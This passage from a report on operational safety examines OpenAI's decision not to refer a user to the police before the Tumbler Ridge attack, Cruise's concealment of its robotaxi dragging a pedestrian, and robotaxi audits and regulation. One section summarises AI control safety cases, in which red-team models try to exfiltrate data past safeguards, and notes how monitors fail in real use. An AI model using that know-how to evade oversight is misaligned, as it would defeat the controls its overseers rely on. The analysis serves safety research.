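Before the attack, OpenAI had faced the opposite complaint. Many people were angry when it disclosed in August 2025 that it reviewed chats and might contact the police. Futurism asked how OpenAI would find a user's precise location, and how it would stop "swatters", people who impersonate someone else and make threats so that armed police go to that person's home. People also confide violent thoughts that they don't intend to act on. If they expect a police visit, some may stop confiding them or move to a chatbot that nobody monitors. The Tumbler Ridge user reportedly told ChatGPT that she would switch to a competitor merely because she disliked its answers.

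Defenders of restraint can also argue that everyone now reads the June conversations knowing what followed. OpenAI's staff had to compare them with those of other users who described violence and, as far as anyone knows, never hurt anybody. Not calling the police would be very hard to excuse if one in five users with similar conversations later attacked someone, but if the rate was one in 50,000, a rule that covered this account would send the police to a great many harmless people. OpenAI cannot calculate this rate from its own records, because it seldom learns what users do after they leave.

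The objections about privacy and false reports are strongest when a company refers users automatically or after a quick look at one message. They are weaker when several employees have read days of conversations and some have concluded that the threat is credible. The plaintiffs say this is what happened in June. If so, a referral would have been reasonable, and OpenAI's revised criteria also support that conclusion.

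Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Officers might have visited the user, removed any weapons or arranged treatment. They might also have found no grounds to act, or acted in June and lost track of her before February. A safety argument can claim that referrals give the police a chance to intervene, but it needs evidence from the police about how often they can use that chance.

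A company can also learn from disagreements among its reviewers. It could record each recommendation to call the police that managers reject, and why they rejected it, then have someone outside the chain of command reread a sample. That person would see whether managers always worried more about wrongful referrals than about missed attacks, or the reverse. Without this check, the company is likely to notice only the type of mistake that most recently caused a scandal.

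### Where the lawsuits stand

Chiang (2026) reported in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that families of victims filed the first seven lawsuits in California, and that staff and students at the school filed 30 more in September 2026. British Columbia sued later that month. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said that OpenAI had refused to share the user's chat history with the province, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. By November there were 41 lawsuits.

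OpenAI first argued that British Columbia was the better place to hear the cases. McIntyre reports that on 18 November OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss all of them. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. The motion was still pending in early December.

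On 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected OpenAI's request to keep the conversations quoted in the lawsuits secret. The Canadian Press reported that Corley ordered their release on 8 December, apart from narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons. The conversations should help outsiders judge how much warning the June reviewers had, but understanding the decision to make no referral will require OpenAI's internal records and staff testimony.

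If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, it will still largely set its own threshold for calling the police unless legislators intervene. Sharma has already asked Canada's federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

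## An incident-response team that withheld a key fact: Cruise, October 2023

In October 2023, staff at Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, had to report what one of their driverless cars had done. This was an easier task than that of OpenAI's reviewers, who had to guess what a user might do months later. On the night of 2 October, the car ran over a woman in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging by the time Cruise briefed the mayor's office and its state and federal regulators the next morning, but nobody giving the briefings mentioned it.

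The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose clients were Cruise and GM. Cruise (2024) filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission, along with a partly redacted appendix by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Smith (2024) pointed out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that they quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but said nothing about GM's.

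### From the collision to the final stop

Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the two documents. The main events were these.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters a crosswalk against the signal and starts to cross the Cruise car's lane. |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 | A Nissan in that lane hits her at about 22 mph without braking. |
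| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane. |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, then runs over her. |
| 1.78 | The car stops. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car. |
| 5.8 | The ADS registers mismatched wheel speeds and begins to stop the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest. |

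Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only by starting to brake at least 0.78 seconds before impact. She landed in its lane at that moment, so even an instant reaction to her landing would barely have been enough. But the car's cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her about two seconds earlier. The ADS did not consider that two other road users might collide, although the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. Exponent concluded that the car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan collision, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures, since they leave those two seconds for braking. Koopman also criticises the car for more than doubling its speed while she was crossing its lane, which it did because the ADS predicted that she would be gone in time. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

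The second movement had a different cause. After a collision, the ADS chose its response partly by what the car had hit and where on the car the impact was. If the front of the car hit a person, the ADS should have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after a side impact it looked for a place to pull over. It worked out the point of impact from the object's last tracked position. At such close range, the car's body hid most of the woman from its laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane, so the ADS recorded a side impact.

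A second error then set the car moving. It was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over should have ended, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the ADS kept looking for somewhere to stop. The design was inadequate for a person lying against the bumper, but Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake, and no software fault in the narrow sense. Exponent added that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

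The car dragged the woman 20 feet because it was attempting a manoeuvre meant to reach a minimal risk condition. Her body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The ADS treated this as a fault in the car and stopped. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to stop.

### An alert that did not wait for an answer

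The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. It alerted Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona but, as Koopman notes, did not wait for a reply. By the time the assistants connected, the car had been moving again for up to three seconds, and the ADS was about to stop it anyway. Their video was also slightly delayed. No one could have understood the scene and intervened in that time.

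According to notes from an internal Cruise review, one remote assistant saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and could see and hear the bumps, while another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either assistant, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

A remote centre can guard against a bad decision after a crash only if the car stays put until someone answers. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a shorter paper on the crash, recommends waiting after any crash with a pedestrian. Koopman suspects that Cruise preferred a quick pull-over because the city had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. That is a reasonable concern after a scraped bumper, but a minute's delay to traffic matters little when a person may be under the car.

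Even if the car had waited, the assistant would still have had to make the right decision. Koopman imagines an assistant who misses the signs that the car is dragging someone and tells it to pull over. The first clip to reach the centre lasted three seconds and showed only the collision, so an assistant relying on it could easily have made that mistake. A live view from the left side of the car would have been far more useful, because the woman's lower legs were visible there throughout. Cruise could have required assistants to check that view and locate everyone involved before letting the car move. If they could not find someone, the car should have stayed stopped.

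The remote staff apparently did not call 911 either. A bystander called two minutes after the crash. When firefighters arrived, they spoke to the centre through the car and told the assistant there to keep it still.

### What Cruise's staff knew, hour by hour

People working for Cruise had direct evidence of the dragging on the night of the crash. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, and noticed blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Someone told the contractor to bring the phone to a Cruise building instead of posting the pictures in the usual chat channel. The contractor thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached an internal database at 2:23 a.m.

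Cruise's incident-response team had meanwhile rated the crash as minor at 9:49 p.m. and raised it to the most serious category at 11:31 p.m. The change paged up to 200 more employees into an online "war room", where discussion soon turned to the news coverage. Early stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled, and a fire department statement also mentioned only the robotaxi. Cruise had good reason to correct this, but its executives spent the next hours choosing video clips that showed the other driver's fault, and at 12:53 a.m. the company issued a press release about the Nissan. Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee, as opposed to a contractor, knew about the dragging by then.

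A 45-second video showing the whole incident was ready at 2:14 a.m. Cruise's system sent no notification until 6:28 a.m., because it first processed all the car's other data. An engineer, the director of systems integrity, had already found out what happened by looking through data from the remote centre. At 3:45 a.m. he told a chat channel with 77 members that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman was underneath.

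More than six hours had passed since the remote assistants connected. Nobody at Cruise is known to have asked them what they saw until 10 October. Koopman therefore recommends a scripted handover, in which the remote centre passes any report of an injury straight to the incident-response team and both keep a log.

The crisis team discussed the dragging at 6 a.m. in a meeting of more than 100 people. During the meeting, the chief operating officer told Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, and five other leaders that the car had moved after the crash. In reply, Vogt suggested simulating how a Cruise car would have behaved in the Nissan's place, according to detailed notes on the report by Luu, a programmer. At 6:45 a.m. the senior leaders considered correcting the press statement and decided against it.

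### What Cruise told the press and each regulator

| Audience on 3 October | What Cruise provided | Did they learn of the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporters | A clip ending around the moment of impact, and a statement that the car stopped at once | No |
| Mayor's office, 10:05 a.m. | The full video, over a poor connection | An adviser reportedly noticed the car move again but did not ask about dragging |
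| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | The full video, which cut out; a complete copy at 1:40 p.m. | Not in the meeting, but later from the copy |
| California DMV and Highway Patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Probably the full video, over a poor connection | No |
| California Public Utilities Commission, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call | No |
| City police, fire and transport agencies, 3:30 p.m. | The full video, over a good connection | Yes, and they asked about it |

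Cruise planned to let the video "speak for itself" to officials and then answer their questions. This worked at the afternoon meeting, where city officials asked to see the recording again and soon established that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. Two of the four Cruise employees at the meeting had not seen the full video before, and the second movement was obvious to them too.

In the morning, the plan depended on the engineer's home internet connection. The video kept freezing at the NHTSA meeting, and at one point he paused it after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. NHTSA had already asked in writing how the car behaved after the impact, and whether the ADS or a remote assistant could tell that someone was trapped. Cruise's staff had prepared an answer about the second movement, and their notes record the deputy general counsel's view that it was the "biggest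 issue". They could have given that answer aloud when the video failed, but they didn't. Someone did remark that the last thing anyone would want is to move a car with a pedestrian underneath, though recollections differ on whether the engineer or a regulator said it first. The remark probably referred to the rescue, but nobody from Cruise pointed out that the car had already moved with the pedestrian underneath.

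The DMV and Cruise disagree about how much of the video Cruise showed at their meeting. The DMV says the video it saw ended at the first stop. Most of the Cruise staff who attended recalled playing the full video, and a forensic check of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably shown the full video, but said the dispute didn't matter because Cruise should have described the dragging aloud.

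Connection problems cannot explain why Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA omitted the dragging. On its reporting form, NHTSA asks for details from before, during and after a crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, which Cruise filed at 2:37 p.m. on 3 October. According to Koopman, the deputy general counsel and the communications director both approved a draft that left it out. In a second report about a week later, the paralegal stated that there were no updates. Cruise did not report that the car had pulled the woman forward until its third report, in early November, after GM pressed for the addition.

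Quinn Emanuel traced much of this to a response with "no captain". Cruise had a written plan for major incidents, but at least one employee said the team abandoned it because it was too laborious. Different people attended each briefing. The chief legal officer said he entered and left the DMV meeting without knowing about the dragging. Senior leaders never gathered the teams to compare what each agency had asked, which would have shown them that the dragging had come up in only one of the day's meetings. They disbanded the war room that evening, less than 24 hours after the crash.

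### Suspension, recall and the end of the robotaxi programme

Forbes made the dragging public on 6 October, quoting a local politician. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits because of the car's behaviour and because the company had not disclosed the pull-over, which the DMV had learned of from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, and in early November it recalled 950 driving systems to install software that would have kept the car still.

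In December, the utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not face sanctions. Cruise offered to pay $75,000, while Fortune (2024) reported that the fine could reach $1.5 million. By January 2024, Vogt had resigned, ten others involved in the briefings had left, and the company had cut 24% of its workforce.

In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the crash fully. The accompanying order, described in ABC News' *NHTSA*, ran for two years, with an optional third, and required quarterly meetings with the agency. In November the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* announced a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year agreement to defer prosecution as long as Cruise cooperated, ran a safety compliance programme and reported on it every year.

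GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding the service and growing competition. The crash alone cannot explain that decision, but it had led to Cruise losing its California permits and more than a year in which its rivals kept growing.

### Poor judgement or intent to mislead

In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. The best support for this is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to the city the same afternoon. Someone hiding the dragging from the DMV would have been unlikely to give the video to agencies that might pass it on, as one of them did. Before the NHTSA meeting, staff also chose the full video over a shorter one because they did not want the agency to accuse them of hiding anything.

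Ten months later Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. This admission and Quinn Emanuel's earlier finding overlap less than they seem to. Cruise made the admission as a company, about the written report, and named no individual. A company may also accept such terms to avoid a trial. Quinn Emanuel was mostly assessing what employees had in mind during a confused morning, and it called its findings provisional. Koopman advises readers to assume that both the law firm's report and Exponent's present Cruise as favourably as possible. After the admission, it would be a mistake to cite the earlier finding as clearing the written report.

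Poor judgement explains the morning briefings well but the hours that followed less well. Some employees said that colleagues were relieved the DMV had not noticed the dragging, and one recalled hearing words to the effect of "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel reasoned, correctly, that this relief does not prove anyone had planned to withhold the information. But anyone who felt relieved knew that the DMV had missed something important, and could have phoned the agency that afternoon. The DMV did not get its own copy of the full video until 13 October.

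Cruise deliberately withheld this fact from the press. After the leaders' 6:45 a.m. meeting, one employee wrote that they were leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Communications staff kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, even though senior members of their team knew it had moved again. They argued that Cruise owed full disclosure to regulators but not to journalists, which might justify declining to comment but not making a false statement.

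Luu argues that the conduct the lawyers condemned is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones. If so, replacing Cruise's managers would not protect another company with the same habits. A safety argument should not depend on staff disclosing bad news unless the company has a procedure that makes them do it.

### Incident reports as evidence

Regulators and companies use incident reports to check whether the claims in a safety argument still hold. In this case, the claim was that a Cruise car would not make things worse after a collision. The dragging undermined that claim. Cruise's first report to NHTSA said that another driver had knocked a person into the robotaxi's path, but it left out the dragging. A reader would therefore have asked only whether the robotaxi could have braked sooner, not whether it had made things worse after the collision.

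The omission could have affected decisions immediately. On 3 October, the DMV's director was at Cruise's offices for an already scheduled meeting about expanding the fleet in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on California's roads for another three weeks, without a recall to change how they responded to a collision.

Cruise's own leaders had the full facts and also did not challenge the claim. At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, engineers asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer said no, citing the cars' overall safety record, and Vogt called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". Cruise counted it as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. But miles driven without such a collision are almost no evidence of how a car behaves after one. The relevant evidence is how the cars had behaved after hitting a person, and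 if this was the first such collision, the only real case so far was a failure. Engineers could have run more tests within days by placing a dummy against or under a car on a closed track and checking whether the ADS kept the car still.

Cruise's written report left out the dragging, the fact that most needed explaining, but NHTSA discovered it from the video that Cruise uploaded. Regulators therefore have good reason to require recordings that run until the car's final stop, as well as a narrative. When Tesla withheld crash narratives, outsiders had too little explanation of what happened.

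Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer approve every report, and that Cruise amend reports promptly as it learns more. These rules are sensible, but the deputy general counsel already knew about the dragging when she approved the first draft. A form with specific questions would be harder to get wrong. The questions could cover every movement of the car from first contact until a tow truck arrives, the position of each injured person at each stop, and what the remote assistants saw.

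A company can also test whether its staff pass on bad news. At Cruise, news of the dragging took about six hours to get from the remote centre to the war room, and about a month to appear in a written report to NHTSA. In a drill, an organiser could give one remote assistant a recording containing a serious fact, tell nobody else, and time how long the fact takes to appear in the draft report.

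## How standards, hazard analyses and regulators treat operating staff

Waymo's remote-assistance programme passed an independent audit in 2025. That December, its assistants fell behind on requests during the San Francisco blackout, and in January 2026 one assistant gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. The audit may still have been accurate, because the auditors compared Waymo's policies and practices with published guidance, and a company can follow guidance closely without knowing how many requests its staff can handle at once.

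### What UL 4600 asks about operations

UL 4600, the standard for safety arguments about autonomous vehicles, works largely through prompts. Wagner and Carlan describe the typical prompt as "Have you considered this?" The prompts cover the data link, maintenance, software updates and the people who deal with the vehicle, as well as the driving software. Under UL 4600, a company sets its own targets for how many remote assistants it employs and how fast they must answer. It then argues that these targets make the service acceptably safe, and an independent assessor checks the argument.

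The standard also stresses assessing how each change to the system affects the argument. Wagner and Carlan want companies to review and update the argument after every safety-relevant change. Such a change need not involve software. When Uber removed the second employee from its test cars in 2017, every claim that relied on that person to spot hazards lost its support.

Once a service is running, UL 4600 relies on safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. Crossing a threshold casts doubt on a particular claim. Lagging indicators, such as crashes and near misses, measure harm directly but accumulate slowly. Leading indicators, such as component failures, may give an earlier warning.

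A company might claim that its emergency hotline gives crews an effective response within a minute. If Waymo had tracked an indicator for that claim, it would have had a formal reason to doubt the claim in June 2025, when five calls from San Francisco's dispatchers brought no effective response. Wagner and Carlan say that a company may even have to ground its fleet while it finds the cause of a violation.

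### Safety arguments for general AI models

Some recent safety arguments for language models also depend on operations, though they cover staff in much less detail. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that uses an AI agent internally and wants to show that the agent will not smuggle out data. A red team, which plays the attacker, builds models that try to smuggle out data in a replica of the company's systems, and the company measures how often its safeguards stop them.

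The argument also depends on the claim that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as they did in the test. Operational hazards can make this claim false even if the test was perfect, as when Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' chats. Human reviewers may also miss more attacks in real use, where attacks are rarer than in the test, just as the radiologists missed more cancers when cancers were rare.

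*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) relies on staff in another way. It describes a hypothetical company that estimates how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, keeps updating the estimate after release, and responds if the risk rises. The safety case therefore depends on how fast staff can notice a new attack and fix the weakness. A company that adopted this approach would need evidence about its response times, much as a robotaxi company needs evidence about its rollback and its hotline.

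### What TÜV SÜD checked at Waymo

The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, published voluntary guidance on remote assistance in 2023. It covers situations in which a vehicle sends a request for help. According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD audited the company's remote programme against this guidance, and the auditors spent several days watching the work on site.

TÜV SÜD also audited how Waymo manages its safety case. It read Waymo's policies for writing claims and finding evidence, and interviewed staff to check that they followed those policies. It compared the results with separate AVSC guidance on assessing safety cases and with the international standard ISO 15026-2. Waymo calls this an audit of its processes. An auditor can confirm that each claim has evidence and an owner without deciding whether the evidence is strong enough.

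An auditor can learn little about rare errors from a site visit. If assistants give a wrong answer once in 1,000 requests and the auditor watches 300 answers, the chance of seeing no mistake is about 74%. The auditor would also need to know the right answer in each case to recognize a mistake.

An auditor who visits on ordinary days learns even less about how staff would cope with a blackout. TÜV SÜD had already evaluated Waymo's first-responder programme before it audited remote assistance, yet San Francisco's dispatchers later waited on hold during the blackout. The programme may well have had a sound procedure for answering calls but too few people to follow it that evening. An auditor could test for this by having colleagues phone the hotline at the same time to simulate a surge. Waymo's account doesn't mention such a test.

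### Searching for hazards before an incident

Someone has to think of a surge before anyone can test for it. In *Risk Assessment for Remote Operation of Level 4 Automated Driving Systems*, Ma, Correa Jullian and colleagues (2024) at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to find such hazards systematically in an imaginary fleet of 100 to 300 robotaxis with no safety drivers. The company running the fleet had bought the cars from a developer. The company's operations centre monitored the cars and could send commands, such as a point to drive to or an instruction to stop, but could not steer or brake them directly.

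The researchers worked through seven steps.

| Step | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed what the car, the operations centre and the maintenance centre each have to do | Three sets of duties |
| 2 | Divided a car's working day into phases, such as driving to a pick-up or dealing with a crash | Five phases |
| 3 | Drew event sequence diagrams, which branch at each success or failure | Four diagrams with over 100 events and 41 outcomes |
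| 4 | Broke normal work into tasks and marked which ones people and software do at the same time | 16 models with over 200 tasks |
| 5 | Drew fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of causes that could produce it | 13 failures traced to over 120 events |
| 6 | Mapped the commands and feedback between people and machines, to find unsafe interactions even where no part has broken | 38 commands and 35 kinds of feedback |
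| 7 | Combined the results and asked who contributes to each hazard, how it develops and what harm follows | 43 hazards with 912 ways of arising |

They then picked out 20 of the 43 hazards that involve the remote staff. The methods overlap by design. A fault tree is good for finding broken parts and missed steps, while the map of commands can reveal an instruction that was transmitted correctly but is wrong for the situation.

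### From a routine trip to a possible collision

One of the 20 hazards is that the operations centre fails to notice that a car needs a fallback. A fallback is what the ADS does when it cannot keep driving normally, such as pulling over or returning slowly to the depot. Correa-Jullian, McCullough and colleagues had already worked out the sequence of events for a car with nobody inside in *Safety Hazard Identification for Autonomous Driving Systems Fleet Operations* (2022).

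The initiating event is that the car is travelling to a destination. Something then interrupts the trip, such as a failing sensor or weather outside the operational design domain. The ADS is the first barrier and should detect the problem and carry out a fallback. If it misses the problem or chooses the wrong response, the second barrier is a person in the operations centre, who has to notice, work out what the car should do and send the command in time. If this also fails, the sequence ends in a risk of collision, the most severe of its five outcomes. If the car stops safely but nobody starts the recovery procedure, the sequence ends with a stranded vehicle.

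A fault tree shows why the second barrier might fail. A fault in the car or poor coverage may break the link without the car's self-diagnosis detecting it. The person may monitor the car poorly, misjudge its condition or depart from the procedure. The car may also send wrong or incomplete information, so that even an attentive person does not notice the problem. The researchers trace some of these failures to maintenance, since a crew that skips a software update can leave the operations centre with misleading information.

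Neither study assigns probabilities to the tree, so the ones here are invented to show how it works. Suppose the link fails in 1% of emergencies and self-diagnosis misses a tenth of those failures, so the link fails undetected in 0.1% of emergencies. Suppose also that the person makes a mistake in 2% of emergencies and the car sends misleading information in 0.5%. Any one of these makes the second barrier fail, so it fails in about 2.6% of emergencies. If the ADS mishandles one emergency in 1,000 and the two barriers fail independently, both fail in about one emergency in 38,000.

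The barriers may not be independent, because both depend on the car's sensors. If half of the ADS's failures come from a sensor fault that also misleads the person, both barriers fail in about one emergency in 2,000, roughly 20 times as often as if they were independent. Drawing the tree helps an engineer spot the shared sensor, but measuring how much it matters requires data from a real fleet.

### Ranking the hazards and the remedies

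Ma and colleagues rated each hazard from 1 to 5 by combining its severity, its expected frequency and how well the car and staff could still prevent harm. They had almost no data on frequency, so they used judgement and preferred to overestimate. Ten of the 20 hazards received the highest rating. Overestimating is a reasonable way to avoid dismissing a danger, but it gives a company little help in deciding which of the ten to address first.

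They also derived 63 remedies for remote operations and scored each as *S* × *C* × *T* × *F*, where a lower score means higher priority. *S* is the safety benefit, from 1 (very high) to 5 (very low). *C*, *T* and *F* are the cost, the time needed and how often the company must repeat the work, each from 1 to 3. A remedy with the greatest safety benefit but the worst score on everything else gets 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which puts it in the lowest priority class.

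Well-designed screens and alarms for remote staff fell into that class because they are expensive. The researchers noticed the problem and added a rule that moves any remedy with a high safety benefit to the top, whatever it costs. Improvements to shift lengths and working conditions ranked near the top without the rule because they are cheap. Multiplying the ratings is questionable, since nothing shows that a cost rated 3 is three times as bad as a cost rated 1. The list is more useful for finding what a company has forgotten than for deciding how much to spend on each remedy.

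### Which later incidents the analysis would have covered

The project ran from July 2022 to June 2023, before any of the incidents in this table.

| Incident | Closest hazard in the study | What the study leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | The operations centre fails to confirm that other road users are involved, or to call first responders | Staff who know what happened and do not tell regulators |
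| Tesla, from July 2025 | None | Remote driving, which the imaginary fleet did not allow |
| Waymo in San Francisco, December 2025 | The operations centre fails to send a stopped car the right command | A queue of requests from hundreds of cars |
| Waymo in Austin, January 2026 | The operations centre sends a wrong command | A person who misdirects a car that is already behaving correctly |
| Apollo Go in Wuhan, March 2026 | The link fails and the car does not reach a safe place | One fault that stops about 100 cars together |

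The Austin case fits the list of hazards better than the diagram. In the diagram, a person steps in only after the ADS has failed, so the worst that person can do is fail to prevent a crash. In Austin, Waymo's car had stopped correctly, and a remote assistant's wrong answer apparently set it moving. An engineer who drew only the diagram would have credited remote assistants with preventing crashes without asking how often they might cause them.

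The blackout in San Francisco shows another limit of the diagram, which follows one car on one trip and allows for only one interruption. A blackout interrupts hundreds of trips at once, and the delay comes from the queue they share. Ma and colleagues recommended rules on workload. They also noted that several cars stopping near a hospital or on an evacuation route could endanger lives, but they generally rated traffic disruption at the second-lowest of four severity levels. In San Francisco, one ambulance blocked by a Waymo car arrived 40 minutes late.

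Correa-Jullian and colleagues acknowledge that fixed diagrams represent feedback and changing conditions poorly. To find a hazard like the blackout, a company could repeat the analysis for the whole fleet, starting with events that affect every car, such as a power cut, a lost network or a bad software release. It could then simulate the queue.

### California's 2026 regulations

A company can decline to do any of this unless a law requires it, and California now requires part of it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that place the main duty on the manufacturer holding the permit. Before a robotaxi company can offer a commercial service, it must test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. It must also prepare a safety case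 that covers the vehicle's hardware, software and operations.

The word "operations" matters more here than the mileage. If a company drives 50,000 miles without a remote assistant leading a car into danger, it can say with 95% confidence only that such incidents happen less than about once every 17,000 miles. A small test fleet also cannot show whether the same staff could support thousands of cars, so the safety case has to cover that.

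California's rules set licensing and training requirements for both remote drivers and remote assistants, so the state treats assistants as staff whose competence affects safety, even though the automated driving system does the driving. The last draft before adoption (California DMV, 2026) also defined cybersecurity to include the systems used for remote assistance. These are sensible minimum standards, but they probably would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, because Waymo already trained and tested its assistants.

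California's 30-second limit applies to calls from first responders, not to requests from cars. Emergency officials can also order robotaxis out of an area electronically, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. That deadline is for sending the instruction, so a car waiting for an assistant at a dark traffic signal could receive it within two minutes and still be there much later.

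Companies must now report immobilisations too. California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the DMV had previously learned of stranded cars only from social media and the news. Companies must report how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their cars stopped together. The last item is a direct way to find common-cause failures.

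The definition is narrow, however, because a stop in a traffic lane counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, on the spot or remotely. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo recorded 1,593 long stops, but people had to move only 64 cars, so at most 64 stops would count. A car that sat at a junction for 40 minutes until an assistant answered would not appear in the figures. The definition does cover remote driving, so if a company in California used remote drivers to free driverless cars stuck in traffic lanes, the reports would show how often. Tesla has not disclosed that figure for its service in Texas.

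Some proposals deal with staffing directly. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) describes a bill with requirements for remote assistants, remote drivers and local incident technicians, backed by civil penalties. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026) reports that a November 2026 draft in Washington, DC, would let the regulator limit remote workers' hours and set a ratio of workers to vehicles.

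A staffing ratio would address the shortage that the blackout exposed, but it has to be based on how many requests arrive on a bad day and how long each one takes. In the earlier invented example, 70 assistants could clear 140 requests a minute while the cars sent 200. Doubling the staff would raise capacity to 280 and prevent the backlog. But if each request then took a minute instead of 30 seconds, capacity would fall back to 140 and the backlog would return.

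### Britain and Germany

Britain and Germany divide the duty differently from California and from each other.

| Place | Who carries the duty | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| California | The manufacturer that holds the permit | Test mileage, a safety case that includes operations, and qualified remote staff |
| Britain | One company for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed company for overseeing journeys with nobody in charge on board | That the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and that the licensed company is reputable, financially sound and competent |
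| Germany | The manufacturer, the vehicle's keeper and a named kind of individual, the technical supervisor | That the vehicle and its link are secure, that supervision is in place, and that the supervisor is qualified |

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates the two jobs that a robotaxi company usually combines. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If a journey has no "user-in-charge" (someone on board who could be asked to take over), a licensed operating company must detect and respond to problems during the journey. One company can hold both roles. The Act leaves much of the detail to regulations, and as of June 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

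This division closes the gap that Australia's transport commission worried about, because someone is responsible for oversight whether or not the ADS is engaged. A duty to detect and respond also fits the events in San Francisco better than a duty to drive safely, because the cars there avoided collisions but Waymo was slow to get them out of the way. The Act also makes it an offence for either kind of company to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. Such an offence is meant to deter reports like Cruise's, which left out that its car had dragged a woman.

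Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives some duties to an individual, the technical supervisor. The supervisor must be able to switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor must also respond to the vehicle's warnings and contact the passengers if it stops. The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, must ensure that somebody does this work and carry insurance that covers the supervisor. The insurance partly addresses Koopman's concern that companies could leave low-paid staff to take the blame for a system's faults, but the supervisor still has personal legal duties.

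German law also specifies in unusual detail how the vehicle must respond to the supervisor. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. It must also enter that condition if the radio link fails, and it must choose the safest possible place to stop. Seven American companies assured Senator Markey that their systems would reject dangerous advice, whereas Germany requires this for approval.

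The requirement would help most with a case like Tesla's fence, if the car detected the danger to people nearby. It would help less with a question like the one in Austin, so proof of compliance should include tests with false answers about signals.

### Proposals for American federal law

US federal law has no equivalent of these duties for remote staff. In March 2026 Senator Markey asked NHTSA to investigate how companies use remote staff. Senator Markey's office (2026) said he would also introduce a bill to require reporting and set standards for where remote assistants work, how they qualify and how much delay is allowed in the connection to the vehicle. According to the office's full report, a vehicle with nobody on board needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a human driver as backup.

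Other proposals would require data or cooperation instead of setting standards for staff.

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
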